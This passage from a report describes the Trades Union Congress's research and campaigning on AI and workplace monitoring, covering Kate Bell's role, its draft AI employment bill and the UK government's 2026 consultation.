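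The BritainThinks poll is better evidence of what workers in general thought. Only 28 per cent were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, and 75 per cent wanted the law to make employers consult workers and get their agreement before introducing new monitoring. Yet 54 per cent were comfortable with the monitoring they already had, and 37 per cent thought it gave a fair record of what happened at work. Workers seem to have objected more to employers extending monitoring without asking them than to monitoring itself.

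A later BritainThinks poll of 2,209 workers for the TUC found that the share who reported monitoring at work had risen from 53 per cent in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2021. All these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

### The legal report and the 2021 manifesto

The TUC commissioned two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, to examine whether the law could deal with technology at work. Allen and Masters (2021), in *Technology Managing People*, found that workers could address some of the problems by making better use of existing equality, privacy and data protection law, but that the law had significant gaps. Their four case studies covered job advertisements that marginalised women, the scoring of applicants from biometric data, productivity monitoring and flawed algorithms.

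A woman who never sees an advertisement, or doesn't know how software scored her application, has little evidence to begin a discrimination claim. Allen and Masters therefore recommended a right to a personal explanation of "high-risk" systems, and registers of the systems an employer uses. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in discrimination cases about these systems, so that the employer would have to show that the system had not discriminated. Everyone involved in supplying and using the technology would be liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent discrimination.

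Most of their 17 recommendations reappeared in the TUC's *Dignity at work and the AI revolution*, a manifesto published in 2021. Its main demands were:

- a legal duty on employers to consult unions before using high-risk AI or automated decision-making
- a right to have a human review high-risk decisions, and to deal with someone in person when an employer makes them
- protection from dismissal or other harm caused by inaccurate data
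- a right to disconnect from work
- a right for workers to collect and use workplace data themselves, for example to support a campaign for better pay

The duty to consult was weaker than the TUC's 2018 demand that unions have a legal right to agree electronic monitoring in advance, which would have let them block it. An employer with only a duty to consult can listen to the union's objections and go ahead anyway. The manifesto encouraged employers and unions to reach agreements on technology, but did not propose to make them compulsory.

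Many of the proposed rights also depended on how "high-risk" was defined. The TUC wanted the broadest definition that would not inhibit harmless uses, and left the details to later guidance for each sector. A narrow definition could have let employers avoid much of the new law, while a very broad one might have subjected routine scheduling software to rules meant for decisions about hiring and dismissal.

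The TUC published *People Powered Technology*, a guide to negotiating over algorithmic management, in 2022, without waiting for new legislation. The guide advised readers to learn how a system works and what data it uses, and to practise explaining it to others, before they start negotiating.

### Who did the research

Mary Towers, a former employment lawyer, led the project on AI and the employment relationship. She was a policy officer in Bell's department and stayed there until May 2025, according to the TUC. A working group of about 20 union representatives and legal experts supported her. Allen and Masters described the legal report as their own and thanked Towers and officials from four unions, but not Bell, for their help. Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that she later worked on a model law that grew out of this research.

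The TUC published the 2018 automation report and the 2020 study without naming an author, and the 2020 study has no foreword. As head of the department, Bell was responsible for Towers's work and probably approved it, but there is no public record of what she contributed to the text. Frances O'Grady signed *Automation and the trade unions* (2021), the article that brought together the research on automation and algorithmic management. In it she called for a permanent short-time working scheme to protect people in jobs threatened by automation, a policy Bell later defended at the Covid inquiry.

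Bell's recorded contributions to this work are her four-day week article, which is about sharing the gains from technology, and her evidence to Parliament. She gave evidence at the 2019 session on automation and, on 2 February 2021, to the House of Lords Select Committee on COVID-19 for its *Living online* (2021) inquiry. The named specialists on algorithmic management in these years were Towers, Allen and Masters.

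## Bell's work on AI as assistant general secretary, 2023 to 2026

The best evidence of Bell's part in the TUC's work on AI is the events she chaired and the statements she made, because the TUC's profile of her does not list AI among her duties and the government's biography, *Industrial Strategy Advisory Council member*, does not mention it. Most of these events and statements date from 2023 and 2024, when she helped bring together the outside organisations that advised the TUC on a draft law.

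### The 2023 conference and the taskforce

On 18 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the TUC held a conference on AI at its London headquarters. Bell gave the welcome address and chaired the first session, on how to govern AI at work, according to the programme in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *TUC conference* (2023). Her panel included the Conservative MP David Davis, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, and speakers from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society.

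On 4 September the TUC launched an AI taskforce to draft a law on AI at work and lobby for it, and several of the speakers took part. Bell co-chaired its advisory committee with Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge. The members included Davis, the Labour MPs Darren Jones and Mick Whitley, and Chris Stephens of the Scottish National Party. Five unions, the CIPD, the British Computer Society and TechUK, the technology industry's trade association, also had seats.

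Bell said that employment law was "way behind the curve" and that the labour market risked "turning into a wild west". She argued that employers as well as workers needed to know where they stood. Rishi Sunak's government preferred light regulation. Its March 2023 white paper had proposed principles for the use of AI but no new legal duties.

The committee met three times. According to a notice in the published bill, the policy is the TUC's and not that of the organisations on the committee. TechUK and the CIPD, which are close to employers, were willing to give advice, but their presence on the committee does not show that they wanted the law.

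The taskforce also asked Sunak to invite workers' groups to his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October, two days before it opened, the TUC and more than a hundred other organisations and individuals published an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that the guest list favoured big technology companies, and that the agenda concentrated on speculative dangers from the most advanced models and neglected harm that AI was already doing. Bell complained that unions and civil society had no proper representation, although AI was already affecting who got hired and fired. A summit on the risks of the most advanced models still had a good case. Few companies build these models, a dangerous model could do harm in any country, and governments in 2023 had little ability to test them. Britain used the summit to launch what is now the AI Security Institute. By July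 2026 the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test the leading companies' closed models before release, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Inviting a few more union delegates would hardly have prevented Britain from launching the institute, so the complaint about the guest list was stronger than the complaint about the agenda.

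### The TUC AI bill

The TUC published its Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill on 18 April 2024, a year after the conference. In the press release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, Bell said that new protections "should be a national priority". Allen and Masters drafted the bill, and many of its ideas came from their 2021 legal report.

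The TUC's 2021 manifesto left "high-risk" to be defined in later guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, by Allen and Masters, applies the term to any decision that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. Data protection law already uses much the same test, but its safeguards for automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. The bill would also cover decisions that AI merely supports.

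Suppose a warehouse company buys an AI system to assess its staff. The system recommends dismissing a woman for poor performance, and her manager considers the recommendation and agrees. Under present law, the manager's involvement would probably take the case outside the safeguards for automated decisions. The bill would cover the case because AI supported the decision and losing a job has legal effects.

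#### Before the dismissal

The company could not use the system for decisions like this until it had done a risk assessment. The assessment would have to describe the system's purpose and logic, the data it used about staff, and how the company would check its accuracy. It would also have to cover risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights. The company would have to share the assessment with the workers affected at least a month before using the system, and discuss with them how to remove or change anything harmful in the system.

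The company would also have to consult the recognised union or, if there was none, other employee representatives. The part of the bill on unions, published by the TUC, requires this consultation to be "with a view to reaching agreement", but the union would have no veto. The company would have to repeat the assessment and both consultations at least once a year. Later assessments would have to record how often human reviewers had changed the system's decisions, which would help to show whether the reviews were genuine.

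#### What the worker could demand

After her dismissal, the woman would have three months to ask for a free written explanation of the decision and how it affected her, and six months to ask for a person to reconsider it. The company would normally have 28 days to respond to each request. The reviewer would need suitable training and the power to change the decision.

She would be wise to ask for the explanation first, because the company would not have to explain a decision it had already reconsidered. The draft also has a bigger gap. An employer could refuse to explain a decision if it was not "reasonably practicable" to provide an explanation, and the exception to the right to reconsideration repeats this wording, including the reference to an explanation. An employer whose system was too opaque to explain might therefore avoid both duties. This looks like a drafting mistake and would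 be easy to correct, but the draft as written would weaken the right to a human review where workers most need it.

#### Who would have to prove what

If the woman complained to an employment tribunal that the company had skipped any of these steps, the company would have to show that it had complied. Dismissing her through "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making would be automatically unfair. She could also apply for interim relief, which allows a tribunal to order an employer to keep paying someone until the full hearing.

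The bill would make a bigger change to discrimination claims. At present a worker must first establish facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place. If the woman believed the system had marked her down because of a disability, the bill would instead require the company to show that neither it nor the system had discriminated. If the company failed to show this, its only defence would be to prove that it had not built or modified the system, had audited every stage of the system's development for discrimination, and had safeguards against discriminatory use. The manager would not be personally liable for relying on the system.

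Allen and Masters included the defence to give careful employers some protection, but it may be hard to use. The audit must cover the collection of training data, and a warehouse company can rarely inspect the data behind a large supplier's model.

#### The bill's limits

A tribunal would award whatever compensation it thought just, up to a maximum that the draft leaves blank. The law firm Linklaters pointed out in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* that this is much milder than the EU's AI Act, under which a company can be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a ban. The bill's own ban, on emotion recognition technology, covers only high-risk decisions that may harm a worker or jobseeker, although the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024)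 describes it as outright.

YouGov polled working adults for the launch and found that 69 per cent thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technology such as AI, which is one of the main duties in the bill. It also found that 86 per cent opposed using AI to make firing decisions. The bill would not forbid this, so many workers may want stricter rules than the TUC proposed.

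### The 2025 "worker first" plan

Labour won the general election in July 2024. The new government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but the TUC complained that the government had said "relatively little" about other AI in an unsigned article for the Involvement and Participation Association, *A Worker Friendly Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jones and Justin Madders, two MPs who had worked on the bill, became ministers, and Madders was responsible for employment rights until September 2025. The government still did not adopt the bill.

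In August 2025 the TUC launched a "worker first" plan for AI that included the bill among many proposals. Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead on technology and AI, wrote the full strategy. He had welcomed the bill in 2024 while working for Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data.

The TUC's plan would attach conditions to public funding for AI research, so that the technology supports workers and does not simply replace them. It would also put workers on company boards, expand collective bargaining, and improve training and social security for people who lose their jobs. Like Bell's 2019 article on the four-day week, these measures are about sharing the gains from technology.

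In *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, Cantwell-Corn also argued that consulting workers makes technology work better. His example was a computer system that the Legal Aid Agency introduced in 2016, without consulting its case workers, to assess lawyers' claims for payment. The system got 19 per cent of assessments wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and a union representative was central to finding the fault. The example shows that staff can spot errors their managers have missed. It is weaker evidence that consultation would have prevented the errors, because the agency might have listened to its staff and still bought a faulty system.

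Bell presented the plan to the press. She said that AI "could have transformative potential" and that workers could share in higher productivity if companies developed it properly. She warned that, left unmanaged, it could "entrench rampant inequality" as employers cut or downgraded jobs and shareholders got richer. She said that "unmanaged disruption is not inevitable or acceptable", but did not ask for a halt to AI or predict mass unemployment.

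The polling company Survation surveyed 2,605 UK adults online for the plan in July 2025. It found that 51 per cent were concerned about the effect of AI and new technologies on their jobs, rising to 62 per cent among workers aged 25 to 34. The results on this question were similar for Labour, Conservative and Reform voters. Half of the public thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping the future of AI, 17 per cent disagreed, and about a third took neither side. The results show broad sympathy for the TUC's aims, but ministers cannot infer from support for a "say" whether voters would support a particular duty on employers.

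### The 2026 evidence to Parliament

In 2026 the TUC repeated the plan in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its submission to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. It asked the government to put the AI bill's provisions into law and to extend collective bargaining law to cover new technology. It also recommended better contributory benefits for people between jobs, an idea Bell had argued for in 2012.

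The submission called a rapid collapse in employment "unlikely" but pointed to job losses among junior staff. It cited a King's College London study of firms whose work was highly exposed to AI. On average, these firms had cut employment by 4.5 per cent and junior posts by 5.8 per cent, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. Some of that rise may be because fewer lower-paid juniors were included in the average.

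The TUC was less convincing when it said that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear. One of its main pieces of evidence was a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The trial used tools from early 2025, and coding agents are now far more capable. The TUC's case does not depend on this point, because the question of who gets the gains is more urgent if AI is already raising output.

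Cantwell-Corn gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. He described British Gas call centres where 500 people faced redundancy as customers turned to AI chatbots. He said the remaining staff had to take the most difficult calls and the company refused to discuss higher pay for this. When Madders asked whether existing regulation was adequate, Cantwell-Corn said no and pointed to the TUC bill. He argued that without a legal minimum, companies that treat staff well "get undercut by the ones who do not".

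### Monitoring law and the government's consultation

The government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring on the same day. Labour had promised in its Plan to Make Work Pay that employers would at least have to consult and negotiate, with a view to agreement, before introducing surveillance technology. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) set out the existing law and asked whether it needed to change.

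An employer must already have a lawful purpose for monitoring workers, tell them how it uses their personal data, and assess the risks of intrusive systems. Discrimination and unfair dismissal law also applies to decisions made with software. But employers have no general duty to consult staff before adopting ordinary workplace technology.

The government offered three options for England, Wales and Scotland:

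- a statutory code of practice, which tribunals could take into account
- a legal duty to consult and negotiate, without having to reach agreement
- guidance with no legal force

It also said it might do nothing if the evidence did not show a clear problem. Only the legal duty would fulfil Labour's promise. Under the code, the dismissed warehouse worker would first have to win an existing type of claim, such as unfair dismissal. The tribunal could then raise her compensation by up to 25 per cent if the company had unreasonably ignored the code. She would gain no new right to an explanation or a human review.

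#### The case against new duties

Madders asked whether ministers planned to legislate on algorithmic pay and workers' lack of bargaining power. The employment rights minister, Kate Dearden, told the Business and Trade Committee that the government first needed to gather evidence. Estimates of the share of employers that monitor staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, partly because researchers define monitoring differently. Ministers also want the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

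The consultation document raised practical objections to a legal duty to consult. A broad definition of monitoring technology could burden employers with consultations about harmless software, while a narrow one would encourage them to design systems just outside it. Companies often introduce software through pilots and updates, so it might be unclear when they had to consult. Small firms without personnel departments would find the process hardest. Martha Lane-Fox, who had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, told MPs that she wanted regulators to make better use of existing rules before adding more, although she agreed that employers should be open about their use of algorithms.

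#### The TUC's reply

The TUC answered the consultation on 28 September with *Make Work Pay*, written by Cantwell-Corn and Isabella Rhodes, a policy and campaigns officer. They argued that employers who introduce monitoring without consulting workers lose their trust and miss out on their expertise. They cited a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 per cent had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. That survey dates from 2020 and covers one union, so it does little to fill the gap in evidence that ministers described.

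The bill addresses some of the practical objections. An employer would consult before first using a system and then once a year, not at every update, though later guidance would set out how risk assessments should deal with changes in what a system does. Ministers could exempt microbusinesses, which the government defines as firms with fewer than ten employees. A firm with 20 staff would probably have to comply in full and might struggle to do so.

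Uncertainty about how common monitoring is seems a poor reason to delay, because a duty to consult would not burden firms that do not monitor workers. Whether consultation leads to better decisions matters more. Cantwell-Corn told MPs that Denmark, which has strong unions, leads similar countries in adopting AI, but acknowledged that Britain could not copy everything Denmark does. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey said at the same hearing that firms which gave junior staff more power to make decisions had gained most from computers. This supports involving workers, but firms that choose to involve them may differ from those that would do so only if the law required it.

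The government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation yet.

### Who does the work now

Cantwell-Corn leads the TUC's policy on AI and has become its main expert witness. Mike Clancy, the general secretary of Prospect, represents the TUC on the government's AI and future of work unit, which monitors changes in the labour market. Paul Nowak speaks for the TUC at its annual congress, where unions set policy through motions. In 2026, delegates unanimously passed a motion calling for workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI, according to *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026), a notice from the Communication Workers Union's Eastern No5 Branch.

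TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh body, has its own project. In November 2026 it published a report on technology at work, developed from a workshop with 20 union representatives (Shipton, 2026, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*).

Bell appears to have made no public statement on AI in the second half of 2026. Her last prominent statement was at the launch of the "worker first" plan in August 2025.
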